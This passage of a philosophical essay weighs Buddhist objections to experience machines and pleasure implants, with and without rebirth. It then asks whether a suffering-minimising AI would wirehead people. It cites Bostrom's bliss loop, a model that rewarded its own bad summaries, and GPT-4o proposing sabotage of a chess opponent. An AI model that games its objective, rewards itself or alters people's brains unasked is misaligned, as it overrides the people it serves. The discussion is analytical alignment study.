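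But the experience machine, unlike the clinic, requires a choice between theories of well-being. A hedonist should plug in, a desire theorist should ask what the person wants, and someone who values real friendship should probably stay out. If the texts are neutral between these theories, they contain no theory of well-being that would settle whether to plug in.

Framarin and Harris mention another possibility, an asymmetric hedonism in which pain makes a life worse but pleasure does not make it better. On that view, the machine would help someone in agony but would not benefit someone without pain.

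Calvin Baker, in *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, disagrees with Hidalgo more directly. On his reading, Buddhists hold that well-being depends mainly on how people respond to what happens, and less on whether it is pleasant. A blood test is unpleasant for everyone, but one patient watches with interest while another has dreaded it all week. If Baker is right, the machine improves the wrong thing, because it changes what happens to its user but not how they respond.

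### If only freedom from craving matters

Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) develops a theory of well-being from Buddhist and Epicurean ideas. According to tranquilism, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving to change it. On this view, pleasure is useful because it removes craving, but intense bliss is no better than quiet contentment.

Suppose you are lying in bed at three in the morning, warm and half asleep. Someone offers you two hours of the greatest pleasure of your life, but you would have to walk through the cold to get it and would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks you might reasonably go if you had made pleasure one of your goals, but that you make no mistake by staying in bed if you are comfortable and don't long for the pleasure.

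A tranquilist would say that the experience machine helps someone whose life is full of craving but does not improve the experience of someone who is already content. Dreamless sleep would be as good as the machine or contentment, since Gloor extends tranquilism to count unconsciousness among the best states.

The obvious objection is that some pleasures seem to make an experience better even when nobody was longing for them. The passer-by who smells jasmine wasn't longing for it, yet most people would say the smell made the walk better. Gloor replies that this judgement compares walks with and without jasmine from outside, and that neither walk lacks anything for the person taking it. That explains why nobody would complain about a walk without jasmine, but it doesn't show that the walk with jasmine is no better, and the hedonist's view that it is better is more natural here.

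Tranquilism also differs from Buddhism in ways that matter for the experience machine. Gloor defines craving as a conscious need to change the present experience. Someone who is enjoying fame in the machine and desperately wants to keep it doesn't want to change anything, so a tranquilist may find no fault with the moment. A Buddhist would call this craving, because craving in Buddhism includes the urge to keep things, and would also point to the user's underlying tendencies.

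Tranquilism also does not require anyone to plug in. Gloor offers it as a theory of experiences only, and allows that other things may matter. He observes that people who want the world to go well are not satisfied with merely believing that it does.

### Craving and ignorance in the tank

One objection Buddhists can make without relying on Nozick's reasons is that the machine feeds craving. Aśvaghoṣa wrote that pleasures no more satisfy a person full of desire than firewood satisfies a fire. In Nozick's first version, the user wakes every two years, finds that the experiences were simulated, and orders more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 9 per cent of those who refused the machine in Weijers's 2014 study gave a similar reason, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

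Nozick later changed the story so that people plug in for life and never learn the truth. Users then have no moment of loss to dread, so the prediction that craving will make them suffer is much weaker, as it is for a pleasure implant that never fails. Still, the machine would probably strengthen craving more than the implant, because it provides things to crave. The cook who loves praise would hear every night that his soup was wonderful, and might never hear a friend say it needed salt.

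Another objection is that the machine deepens ignorance, but this depends on what the user is ignorant of. The novelist doesn't know she is in a tank, but even an arahant can be ignorant of ordinary facts like that. If someone secretly plugged in an arahant, she would be mistaken about where she was but still free of craving.

Buddhists want to end ignorance about impermanence, suffering and the self, and whether an experience machine would help depends on its program. In later legends of the Buddha's youth, his father tries to prevent him from ever seeing an old, sick or dead person. A machine that hid ageing and loss would shield its user from them more effectively than a palace could. But a machine could equally simulate funerals and a meditation retreat. Feelings in the machine are real, and they arise and pass as they do elsewhere. Hidalgo is therefore right that a user could learn from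 them, though he should add that few people would choose to experience funerals.

Nozick granted that limited time in the machine might teach people something or change them for the better. Baker similarly thinks Buddhists should welcome brain stimulation if it helps meditators see that there is no self. The Buddhist objection on grounds of ignorance therefore applies to most of the programs people would choose, not to the electrodes.

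### Leaving others behind

Some people in the surveys refused because they had responsibilities to a partner, a child or others who depended on them. Researchers usually count such answers as errors, since the question is only about what would be good for the person plugging in. A Mahāyāna Buddhist would consider these responsibilities the best reason to refuse.

Baker describes the ideal bodhisattva as someone who willingly keeps being reborn for the sake of others. The first of the four traditional bodhisattva vows begins, "Beings are numberless; I vow to save them." A person who has taken this vow cannot enter the experience machine while anyone outside it is still suffering, however good the simulated experience is.

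Śāntideva argued for such impartiality partly from the absence of a self. If no self owns my suffering, he reasoned, I have no special reason to prevent it before yours, because what makes suffering worth preventing is the same in both cases. Critics reply that I can still have a particular concern for the stream of experiences that includes mine without believing in a self. But anyone who uses the no-self doctrine to dismiss Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine, as Hidalgo does, will find it hard to ignore Śāntideva's reason for not entering it alone while others suffer.

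This is a separate objection, which shows only that other people need the user, not that plugging in would be bad for the user. It has less force in early Buddhism, which Baker reads as concerned mainly with ending one's own suffering, although compassion is part of the training. It also doesn't apply to a nurse who spends a weekend in the machine and returns to work rested.

### What if everyone is plugged in?

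Nozick tried to set aside duties to others by supposing that everyone else can plug in too. Weijers asked 140 Americans what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent chose a permanent place in a machine. In a second group of 101, who imagined that their family and friends were already in machines of their own, 68 per cent did. Many people, then, value reality largely for the people they know. The bodhisattva's reason is broader, because it applies to strangers as well.

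For a bodhisattva, "everyone" would have to include pigs, fish and any being that might be born later. Nozick told readers to ignore the question of who would look after the tanks, but a bodhisattva would probably volunteer to do it.

Suppose the tanks maintain themselves and hold every sentient being, so there is no pain left to relieve out of compassion. Baker would reply that the machines are only palliative, because their users carry delusion and craving into the next life, but that reply is much weaker if there is no next life.

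It would still matter whether the users could reach one another. In separate tanks, a man might spend forty years comforting a simulated friend without helping anyone. But Nozick also imagined a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, with each person experiencing their own part of it. In that machine, the man could comfort a real friend. A bodhisattva could teach in such a world, which would be rather like the Pure Land. Nozick still objected to it because it was cut off from actuality, but a Buddhist would have much less reason to object.

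The two views also differ on Nozick's result machine, which produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced. Nozick was disturbed by the idea of machines living our lives for us. But a bodhisattva should welcome the machine if it could free just as many beings, unless freeing them required the bodhisattva to be there in person.

Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which machines keep every sentient being in constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent thought it was a good future to aim for, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But her machine offered no friends or adventures, even simulated ones, and participants may have found that boring or disgusting. Compassion is a strong reason not to be among the first to plug in, but it would give little reason to object once every being was safely inside, unless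 those beings still needed liberation.

| Reason to refuse | Nozick | Buddhists |
|---|---|---|
| People want to really do things | Yes | Only where the action helps someone |
| People want to be a certain kind of person | Yes | Character matters, but it persists in the tank and belongs to no lasting self |
| People want contact with reality | Yes | Insight matters, and some programs would allow it |
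| The machine feeds craving | Not one of his reasons | Yes, especially if the pleasure can stop |
| The machine hides impermanence | Not one of his reasons | Yes, with most programs people would choose |
| The user abandons others | Set aside by supposing that they can plug in too | Yes, above all in Mahāyāna, while anyone outside needs help |

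## Do the objections survive without rebirth?

Buddhists have often objected that engineered bliss cannot be enough because another life follows this one. But many contemporary Buddhists are agnostic or sceptical about rebirth, as Baker notes, and most people outside the tradition never believed in it. If this life is the only one, some objections to wireheading may no longer hold.

### What rebirth adds to the case

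In Access to Insight's *Pathama Sukha Sutta*, a wanderer named Sāmaṇḍakāni asks Sāriputta what is pleasant and what is painful. Sāriputta answers that rebirth is painful and its absence is pleasant. Anyone who is reborn can expect cold and heat, hunger and thirst, excrement and urine, fire, punishment, weapons, and anger at relatives and friends. But if death is the end, a dead person escapes all of this, whether or not they ever meditated.

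If people are reborn, the bliss from an implant doesn't last, its user's tendencies carry over into later lives, and death doesn't end suffering. Even if we made someone the happiest person in the world, or turned the whole earth into a utopia, the people we helped would still die, be reborn somewhere else and suffer again. Baker calls this general difficulty the "samsaric futility problem", after saṃsāra, the round of rebirth.

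According to Thanissaro's *Truth of Rebirth*, the Buddha defined the four stages of awakening by how many rebirths remain, from up to seven for a stream-enterer to none for an arahant. Without rebirth, the stages can be defined only by which fetters a person has shed, and two of those fetters are desires for life in the heavens.

### Westerhoff's argument

Westerhoff (2017), in *Buddhism without Reincarnation?*, argues that Buddhism is incoherent without rebirth:

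1. The goal of the Buddhist path is to end suffering completely and permanently.
2. A person's mind depends on their body, and nothing of it continues after the body dies.
3. So death ends all of a person's suffering, completely and permanently.
4. So death alone achieves the goal, and nobody needs to train in ethics, meditation or wisdom to reach it.

This argument is about whether certain beliefs are consistent. Westerhoff does not recommend dying, and the philosophers who have answered him agree that a view with this consequence contains a mistake. Baker gives a crisis line number before discussing the argument, and any reader who finds the argument personal would do well to talk to such a service or to someone they trust.

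Buddhists might say that practice at least reduces suffering in the meantime. Westerhoff answers that they would then be choosing less suffering over none, which makes no sense if ending suffering is the only goal.

Compassion does not solve the problem by itself. Someone devoted to relieving others has a reason to stay alive, but if only suffering counts, the best outcome would be a world with nobody left to suffer. Some classical Indian texts mention a sect, the Saṃsāramocakas, who supposedly killed living beings to free them. Only their opponents describe them, and they may never have existed. Baker thinks we have decisive reason to reject any theory that implies destroying all sentient life would be best.

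Westerhoff's solution is to reject the second premise and keep rebirth. He proposes that Buddhists work out what their doctrine of mental continuity requires, then look for compatible positions in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Amod Lele, a philosopher and a Buddhist, replies in Indian Philosophy Blog's *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* that this resembles creation science, which starts from a conclusion and then makes excuses for it. The best evidence for rebirth Lele knows of is Ian Stevenson's research, but Stevenson himself called his cases only "suggestive of reincarnation". The cases also show no link between how well someone behaved and what their next life was like.

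Lele has also argued, tentatively, that belief in rebirth is itself a form of clinging to the self (Indian Philosophy Blog's *A Buddhist argument against rebirth*). This may explain why some people believe in rebirth, but it doesn't show whether rebirth happens. The argument also fits poorly with Sāriputta, who wanted rebirth to stop.

### The same reasoning favours bliss

Suppose Westerhoff's premises are true and two people die of old age. One meditated for forty years and became an arahant, and the other got a perfect pleasure implant at twenty. Both lives end in the same way, but the meditator had years of ordinary distress before awakening and bodily pain even after it. If the only aim is to have as little suffering as possible, the implant is the better choice.

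Anyone replying to Westerhoff has to explain why a life is worth continuing when death would end suffering just as well. The easiest explanation is that life contains pleasure, but that also favors the implant, which would provide more of it. To answer Westerhoff and object to the implant, Buddhists need to name something good that both the dead and the blissful wirehead lack.

### More to life than the end of suffering

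In *Beyond the removal of suffering*, on the Indian Philosophy Blog, Lele answers that Buddhists should value other things too. When he first heard of India's renouncers, at six, he objected that people who free themselves from sorrow also free themselves from joy. He still thinks so, and it is a major reason he married instead of becoming a monk. He accepts that suffering is bad but denies that preventing it always comes first. For example, someone can know that a marriage will bring grief and still think it worth having.

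Westerhoff doubts that views like this are still Buddhism. Lele replies that most Buddhists have cared about more than liberation. Thai Buddhists, for example, have long loved the *Rāmāyaṇa*, a Hindu epic, and scenes from it cover the walls of their most sacred temple. But in *Naturalizing Śāntideva’s eudaimonism* (Love of All Wisdom, 2017), he concedes that Śāntideva could not have accepted this answer, because it gives value to things other than virtue and liberation.

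The answer also weakens the case against wireheading. Once Buddhists accept that there are other goods, a hedonist can propose pleasure as one of them. Lele could object that the implant leaves out marriage and friendship, but many people who know nothing about Buddhism would make the same objection.

### Buddhism without karma or nirvana

In *Can a Naturalistic Buddhism Make You Happy?*, the American philosopher Owen Flanagan cuts more, removing karma, rebirth and nirvana. He keeps a view of the world as events rather than things, a preference for experience over scripture, and an ethics of compassion. This is often called naturalized Buddhism. Its aim is flourishing, which takes more than an absence of suffering. Flanagan says that taking aspirin for a headache ends your suffering but doesn't necessarily make you happy.

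Flanagan's account counts against both death and the implant. He thinks flourishing depends on worthy aims and good relationships, which are not inside anyone's head, so electrical stimulation of the brain could not supply them.

But this is a long way from what the Buddha taught. In *Could the Buddha Have Been a Naturalist?*, Lin (2019) argues that the Buddha's foremost concern was liberation. Finnigan's *Examining the Bodhisattva's Brain* disputes Flanagan's claim that all Buddhists share a core idea of flourishing. In *Buddhism and the Scientific Image*, Flanagan (2014) is inclined to accept the philosopher Charles Goodman's charge that he has abandoned karma, since he keeps only the ordinary effects of what people do.

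Flanagan's view of insight is the most damaging concession. Meditators might become less selfish because they see that the self is an illusion. Or meditation might make them feel less of a self, whether or not they have one, by altering their consciousness, perhaps through something like a hallucination. Flanagan favours the second explanation. If he is right, a meditator has not necessarily understood anything that the user of a well-designed device has missed. Both have had a helpful change in experience, which the device may produce more quickly.

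### Flawed but worth living

In *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?*, Baker answers Westerhoff's worry by denying that an experience is bad overall just because it involves dukkha.

Baker describes three kinds of dukkha, none of which depends on rebirth. People suffer when they react to pain with aversion. They are dissatisfied when something they like changes or ends. And everything they care about depends on causes they can barely control, so they can't find final happiness in it.

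Suppose you are walking by a lake when sunlight breaks through the clouds, and you feel grateful to be alive. Part of you may want the colours to be brighter, and you cannot make the view last, so in Buddhist terms the experience is dukkha. Baker thinks the walk is still good, just as a masterpiece with one misprint is still a masterpiece. If enough of a life is like this, the life is worth living even without awakening, and an early death would be a loss.

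This is a persuasive answer to Westerhoff, but if the walk can be good despite a trace of craving, then eighty years of implanted pleasure can be good too. Baker says in a footnote that life as a god is good, except that it eventually ends. He also says the Buddhist path is urgent partly because a bad rebirth is possible, so people who expect no rebirth have less reason to hurry.

His essay on utilitarianism suggests that Buddhists may positively value the conscious experience of being free from dukkha, not only the absence of dukkha. This does more to exclude the implant, since a wirehead who still craves lacks that experience, as do the dead. But someone whose craving a surgeon had removed would have it.

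A reader commenting on Love of All Wisdom's *Without rebirth, suicide* (2010) similarly suggested that nibbāna includes a life lived free of greed, hatred and delusion. Lele doubted that this fits the texts. He asked why, if living that way was the goal, the tradition gave its grandest name, mahāparinibbāna, to the Buddha's death. The reader answered that "mahā", or "great", probably just marks the death as the Buddha's own. Lele found some of the replies promising but remained unsure.

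### An older problem than science

Evan Thompson, commenting on Lele's defence of Buddhism without rebirth, points out that this problem predates modern science. Ancient Indian materialists thought that everyone ceases to exist at death. Classical Buddhists denied this of ordinary people, but they struggled to explain how an arahant's final death differed from ceasing to exist. Tilmann Vetter, a scholar of early Buddhism, wrote in 1988 that without rebirth nobody needs a path to salvation, though he thought a modern Buddhist could still follow the Buddha by rejecting a purely negative view of the goal.

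Some later Buddhists taught that all beings have a buddha-nature, something positive that liberation reveals. Thompson notes that this comes very close to Vedānta, a Hindu philosophy with an eternal self, whose existence Buddhists deny.

His point is a problem for traditional Buddhists as well as modern ones. Westerhoff's remedy, restoring rebirth, explains why an ordinary death does not end suffering. But it does not explain what is good about an arahant's death, after which there is no rebirth, so it only postpones the difficulty until then.

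Belief in rebirth can even raise the problem in another form. Prince Pāyāsi, a sceptic in the *Sutta Pitaka*, denies that there is another world. One of his arguments, listed in Dharmafarer's *Pāyāsi Sutta*, asks why good people, who expect to go to heaven, do not kill themselves. The monk Kumāra Kassapa tells him about a pregnant woman who was so impatient to learn whether her child would inherit that she forced the birth, and both died. He says that good people do not hurry what is unripe, and that the longer they live, the more they can do for others. The second reason would be just as good if there were no heaven.

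### The objections in a single life

Assume, then, that people live once, and that nibbāna is at most a way of living without greed, hatred and delusion.

| Earlier objection | In a single life | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tendencies pass into the next life | There is no next life | Falls |
| Heavenly bliss ends in a bad rebirth | There is no later birth | Falls |
| Unconsciousness only postpones suffering | The sleeper never wakes | Falls |
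| The user never reaches an unconditioned nibbāna | There is none to reach | Falls |
| Bliss ends, and greed makes its loss painful | The device may fail before the user dies | Becomes a bet on reliability |
| Comfort removes the motive to practise | The user cannot cope if the device fails | Becomes a bet on dependence |
| Craving grows back if ignorance remains | It may, depending on the procedure | Becomes a bet on reliability |
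| Greed, hatred and delusion remain | They do, with the pleasure implant | Stands as a claim about what liberation is |
| The user lacks understanding | This is just as true | Stands if understanding matters |
| The user abandons others | Other people still need help | Stands |
| Someone may force the device on a person | This is just as wrong | Stands |

One objection that fails without rebirth is that heaven is a trap. Buddhists could once tell people to give up ordinary joys because nirvana was incomparably better. A comment on Love of All Wisdom's *Grappling with impermanence* (2020) notes that this requires faith in an outcome one has never seen. If there is no such outcome, giving up those joys looks much less worthwhile.

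Relying on an implant for bliss is still a serious risk without rebirth. According to Metapsychology's *A Mirror Is for Reflection*, Goodman discusses new conceptions of karma that look for the effects of actions in a person's own mind during this life. The greed that builds up while an implant works would be one such effect. But in the traditional view the bliss was certain to end, whereas without rebirth it might last for the rest of the person's life. Training the mind then serves as protection in case the device fails, and how much training is worthwhile depends on how likely that is.

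Several of the objections that hold up do not depend on rebirth. Sāriputta defines nibbāna without mentioning another life, and a crying child needs comforting whether or not anyone is reborn.

### Eighty faultless years

Suppose a woman chooses a pleasure implant at twenty. She never needs a larger dose, and machines feed her and keep her safe. The implant works without fault until she dies in her sleep at a hundred.

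None of the risks she took ended up harming her. Her greed may have grown every year, but she never lost what she was greedy for. She never needed the skill of facing pain calmly. If someone had persuaded her to spend ten years on retreat first, she would have suffered more in those years than she did without the retreat.

However, she could not have known this at twenty. If an implant has a one per cent chance of failing in any given year, it has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting eighty years without a failure. Even if the annual risk were one in a thousand, about one user in thirteen would experience a failure over the same period. A sensible buyer would therefore want some training in case the implant failed.

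She might also have been wrong about rebirth. In the *Kālāma Sutta*, the Buddha tells a group of undecided villagers that a person without hatred or ill will can expect a good rebirth if there is another life, and has at least lived happily in this one if there isn't. The wirehead does well only if there is no other life. This gives someone who is unsure about rebirth a reason to practise, but very little reason to someone who thinks it extremely unlikely.

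Greed, hatred and delusion are harder to assess. The woman grasped at her bliss to the end, but the grasping never hurt her. Buddhists could reasonably say that a greedy character is bad in itself, but that claim is not about suffering.

She also lacked insight. Whether that was a loss to her depends on whether understanding is worth having when it prevents no suffering, and the answer is the same with or without rebirth.

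What she did for others is easier to judge. She helped nobody for eighty years, though she could have, and this objection is equally strong with or without rebirth.

But it depends on the kind of bliss. Suppose her implant had given her Pearce's gradients instead, and she had spent those years as an attentive and cheerful nurse. She would still have clung to her happiness, but it would be hard to find anyone the clinging had harmed, including her.

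## Would these objections stop an AI from choosing bliss?

The woman with the faultless implant chose it for herself. Suppose instead that an AI chooses such implants for millions of people because somebody has told it to minimise suffering.

### Why altering brains scores well

Such a system is an optimizer, so it compares actions by how much suffering each would leave. It could cure diseases, prevent wars and raise wages, but this would take decades, and healthy people in comfortable homes would still worry and grieve. It could instead act directly on the brain, where all these causes of distress have their effect. A cheap, reliable implant would score better than a century of social reform, and the instruction gives the system no reason to prefer reform.

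The best-known version of this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary by the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, he imagines programmers who tell an AI to make people smile, so it paralyses their faces. When they forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. An AI told to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and keeps them on a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI does what people ask in a destructive way they did not foresee, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the book.

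Bostrom also pointed out that programmers would ultimately have to define happiness in mathematical operations and memory addresses. Language models have removed part of this difficulty, since they use the word sensibly without anyone defining it in code. But a model that discusses happiness well may still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Africa and Ting's model, for example, learned to give itself high marks for bad summaries.

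A hedonist might not count the bliss loop as a failure at all, if the electrodes produced real liking.

### Reasons that come from the objective

An AI has a principled ground for rejecting bliss if the rejection follows from its objective rather than from an added prohibition. A capable optimizer may find a way around a prohibition, as the smile example illustrates. Suppose a woman asks a gardener to get rid of her weeds, and he paves over the garden. If she forbids paving, he can use gravel. She would not have needed to forbid either if she had asked for a bed of roses.

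An empirical objection does follow from the objective of minimising suffering. A system with that objective will reject an implant if it expects the implant to cause more suffering later. But it will also try to fix that problem, and the objection will no longer apply once it has built a better implant.

An independent objection affects the system's choice only if someone has given it other values, such as friendship or freedom. Doing so may well be wise, but its choice would then depend on those values rather than on the Buddhist account of suffering.

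A constitutive objection gives an AI a principled reason to reject bliss only if the AI's objective uses the same definition as the objection. A bliss loop fails if the task is to end greed, hatred and delusion, but an AI whose task is to minimise painful feeling has no reason to reject the loop for leaving its patients greedy.

### Distress as an error signal

Several researchers have tried to bring Buddhist ideas into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists "contemplative alignment" among several approaches. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, by Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), makes the most detailed proposal. It proposes building four principles into an AI's basic model of the world: mindfulness of its own processes, emptiness (treating every belief and goal as provisional), non-duality (drawing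 no strict line between itself and others) and boundless care.

They describe these principles using active inference, a theory in which a system acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. They model emptiness by putting an exponent on the system's prior beliefs and goals, which count in full when the exponent is one and count less as it falls towards zero. They model care by increasing the weight the system gives to signs of distress in others, so that the system treats other people's suffering as its own error signal.

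However, an implant or a sedative would also remove the signs of distress. An AI of this design that stimulated people's brains until they stopped showing distress would be wireheading in both senses, because it would also be shutting off its own error signal.

Emptiness might help, because Laukkonen and colleagues intend it to prevent an AI from pursuing any single goal without limit. An AI that held "minimise suffering" lightly might hesitate before wireheading a whole population. But one of their sample rules makes relieving suffering the "foundational criterion" for interpreting the others, another says that no objective is final, and they do not say which takes priority. Emptiness could also weaken an AI's objections to bliss, because the AI could hold those lightly too.

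They come closest to an answer when they say that care must work over long periods, because suffering is sometimes necessary for a later good, as in raising a child. This counts against an implant that stunts people, but only if the AI already knows what people should grow into. In a more speculative passage, they base concern for others on the "intrinsic value of positive conscious experiences", which a hedonist could use to defend the implant. They never discuss whether an AI might relieve suffering by inducing pleasure.

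Their pilot experiment does not test for it either. They gave GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests on topics such as self-harm, defamation and hate speech. The model answered each prompt without extra instructions and then under six sets of contemplative instructions. Its average safety score out of 100 was 59.4 without instructions, 71.6 with instructions about boundless care and 74.7 with all four principles combined, the last a large improvement (0.96 standard deviations). With instructions about emptiness alone, it scored 64.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

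GPT-4o also graded the answers, and 40 per cent of the grade was for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, which the model had more or less been instructed to show. So the result may partly reflect a model following instructions to sound compassionate. It provides little evidence of what an AI would do if it could act on people's brains.

### Care without an end

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) translates dukkha as "stress" and defines it as the gap between a being's current state and its optimal state. It defines care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find and relieve it. The paper compares minds by the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it, a dog probably cannot care about something two months from now and a hundred miles away, and a bodhisattva's goals have no limit in time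 or distance.

The trouble with this definition is that a gap can be closed by changing either the circumstances or the goal. If a room is at 15 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, someone can heat the room or turn down the thermostat. An AI could likewise improve people's circumstances, or change their brains so that they no longer want anything better. Doctor and colleagues do not say which it should do. They favour enlarging our goals, as a bodhisattva does, over dissolving them, but this concerns the helper's own goals, and a bodhisattva whose goals are limitless might still decide that everyone else would be better off without goals.

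They also say that the bodhisattva's project has no end state, because greater intelligence always brings new problems. Although a permanent bliss loop looks like an end state, their point is about how a mind keeps growing, and it gives the AI no reason to think that people in bliss are missing anything. The AI's own project could still continue, because after wiring up everyone on one planet it could look for another.

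### Seven points of view

In *PRISM*, Diamond (2025) proposes that an AI consider a problem from seven points of view, ranging from immediate survival to a "nondual" outlook without boundaries between self and world. The AI answers from each point of view separately, combines the answers, looks for conflicts and revises. Buddhist ethics is one of six moral traditions that Diamond tries to accommodate.

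In one test, a system had full access to its opponent's chess program. GPT-4o suggested sabotaging the program, but the same model using PRISM recommended playing well. An AI that consulted all seven of PRISM's points of view might also reject a bliss loop, since one of them is about making sense of one's life as a story. This objection would be independent because it relies on a value other than ending suffering.

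This protection has two gaps. First, Diamond calls a need satisfied when the part of the mind responsible for it stops sending signals. Food stops hunger signals, but a drug might too. Second, he relies on Pareto optimality, which means that no goal can be advanced further without setting another back. This does not guarantee balance. If one of two children gets a whole cake, the result is Pareto optimal, because the other can get a slice only by taking it from the first. A bliss loop could be Pareto optimal in the same way if nothing else served the desire to feel good equally well. Diamond acknowledges that there are usually many Pareto-optimal outcomes and that choosing between them requires further values.

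### Machines that do not suffer

Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, discuss what people might do to machines. Following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, they hold that a being suffers when it identifies with a bad feeling it cannot escape. They reject building machines without bad feelings, because a machine has to prefer success to failure. They cite simulations in which a mixture of good and bad feelings motivated agents better than good feelings alone. This is some evidence against Pearce's gradients, though it is unclear how far simulated feelings resemble real ones.

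Their main proposal is to train the machine to identify with awareness itself instead of with its model of itself. Bad feelings would still arise and guide its behaviour, but the machine would not identify with them. The training would borrow from Tibetan meditation and include reading about consciousness, "perhaps the present paper". They also suggest switching off the machine's self-consciousness during routine work and turning it back on for difficult decisions.

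Agarwal and Edelman's main proposal resembles induced insight, and their other proposal resembles unconsciousness, though the machine would keep working. They avoid the pleasure shortcut, but for the practical reason that bad feelings are useful. Their work also suggests that an AI applying Buddhist ideas to people might leave their pains in place and alter their sense of self.

### Doubts about the whole approach

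Some of the doubts come from people working on such projects. *ArGen* (2025), which draws on Indian religious traditions, describes turning philosophical ideas into machine-readable rules as "inherently reductive". *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026), which looks at mental health, says it is still hard to assess systematically whether and how contemplative principles improve alignment. Laukkonen and colleagues worry that companies will call a product "compassionate" for the sake of the brand.

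Adding compassion may not be enough. *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* warns that AI without proper constraints may come to see people as inefficient beings to be subdued, and recommends Buddhist compassion as part of the remedy. But an AI that chooses the bliss loop may already care about suffering. It lacks a definition of suffering that would count the bliss loop as a failure.

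### Five verdicts

The Buddhist texts do offer such a definition. The table gives the verdicts on the five test cases.

| Intervention | Verdict | Objection that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent pleasure | Not liberation, because greed, hatred and delusion all remain | Constitutive, and also empirical if the device could fail |
| Permanent absorption | Not liberation, because it suspends greed without removing it | Constitutive, empirical if the device could fail, and independent because the user cannot help anyone |
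| Permanent unconsciousness | Not liberation, but it ends suffering if no other life follows | Constitutive, and also empirical if there is rebirth |
| Removal of craving without understanding | Ends nearly all suffering, but is not awakening because delusion remains | Constitutive, but only about delusion, and independent because ignorance can harm others |
| Induced insight | Awakening | None to the result, though there may be independent objections to the method |

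Buddhists can reject permanent pleasure most clearly, because it is the only one of the five that leaves greed active.

### An implant, a sedative and a teacher

Suppose an AI is deciding what to do for a forty-year-old woman who has a bad back, worries a lot and will live to eighty. Without help, she would suffer ten units a year. The AI can give her a pleasure implant, a sedative that keeps her in dreamless sleep, or a good meditation teacher, who would reduce her suffering to six units a year. The numbers are invented, but they show how the ranking of the three options depends on the assumptions.

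If the AI counts only painful feeling and nothing goes wrong, the implant and the sedative both score zero, and the teacher scores 240 over the forty years. If the AI also counts pleasure as good, as a hedonist would, the implant ranks first.

Suppose the implant and the sedative might each fail permanently. If the implant fails, the woman suffers thirty units a year because her greed has grown, but if the sedative fails, she goes back to ten, because she strengthened no habits while she slept.

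| Chance of failure each year | Implant | Sedative | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| 1 per cent | 217 | 72 | 240 |
| 2 per cent | 385 | 128 | 240 |

If pleasure feeds greed, the implant ranks below the teacher once the yearly risk is a little over one per cent. But the sedative ranks above both, so an AI that accepted the Buddhist warning about pleasure, and still counted only painful feeling, would sedate the woman.

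Two other premises would also favor the teacher. The first is rebirth: if the woman's tendencies continue through thousands of later lives, forty years matter little by comparison, and only the teacher affects the later lives. The second is the Buddhist definition of the goal. If the AI's task is to weaken greed, hatred and delusion, the teacher is the better choice if the teaching makes any progress at all, even if both devices work perfectly and there is no rebirth.

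For this to work, the AI must count dispositions to crave. If it counted only moments of craving, the sedative would get a perfect score, because a sleeping woman craves nothing. The AI must also aim for living people who are free of greed, because total greed would be lowest if nobody were alive.

### A shortcut that Buddhists might favour

The AI chose the teacher partly because it had only two other options. Suppose it could also operate on the woman to permanently remove her craving, leaving her other motives intact. The operation would reduce her greed and hatred more than forty years of meditation does for most people. An AI whose objective was to end craving would therefore choose the operation over the teacher.

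Many people who are horrified by the bliss loop would dislike this almost as much, because the AI would still be changing people's brains instead of improving their lives. Buddhists can object that the woman still has her delusions. But if the AI must also end delusion, it will look for a way to induce insight, which may also involve acting on the brain.

The Buddhist account also gives an AI less reason than most moral views do to prefer improving people's circumstances, because it locates the main problem in their minds. An AI that accepted this diagnosis would have a principled reason to reject an electrode in the pleasure centre, but it might still want to put one in another part of the brain.
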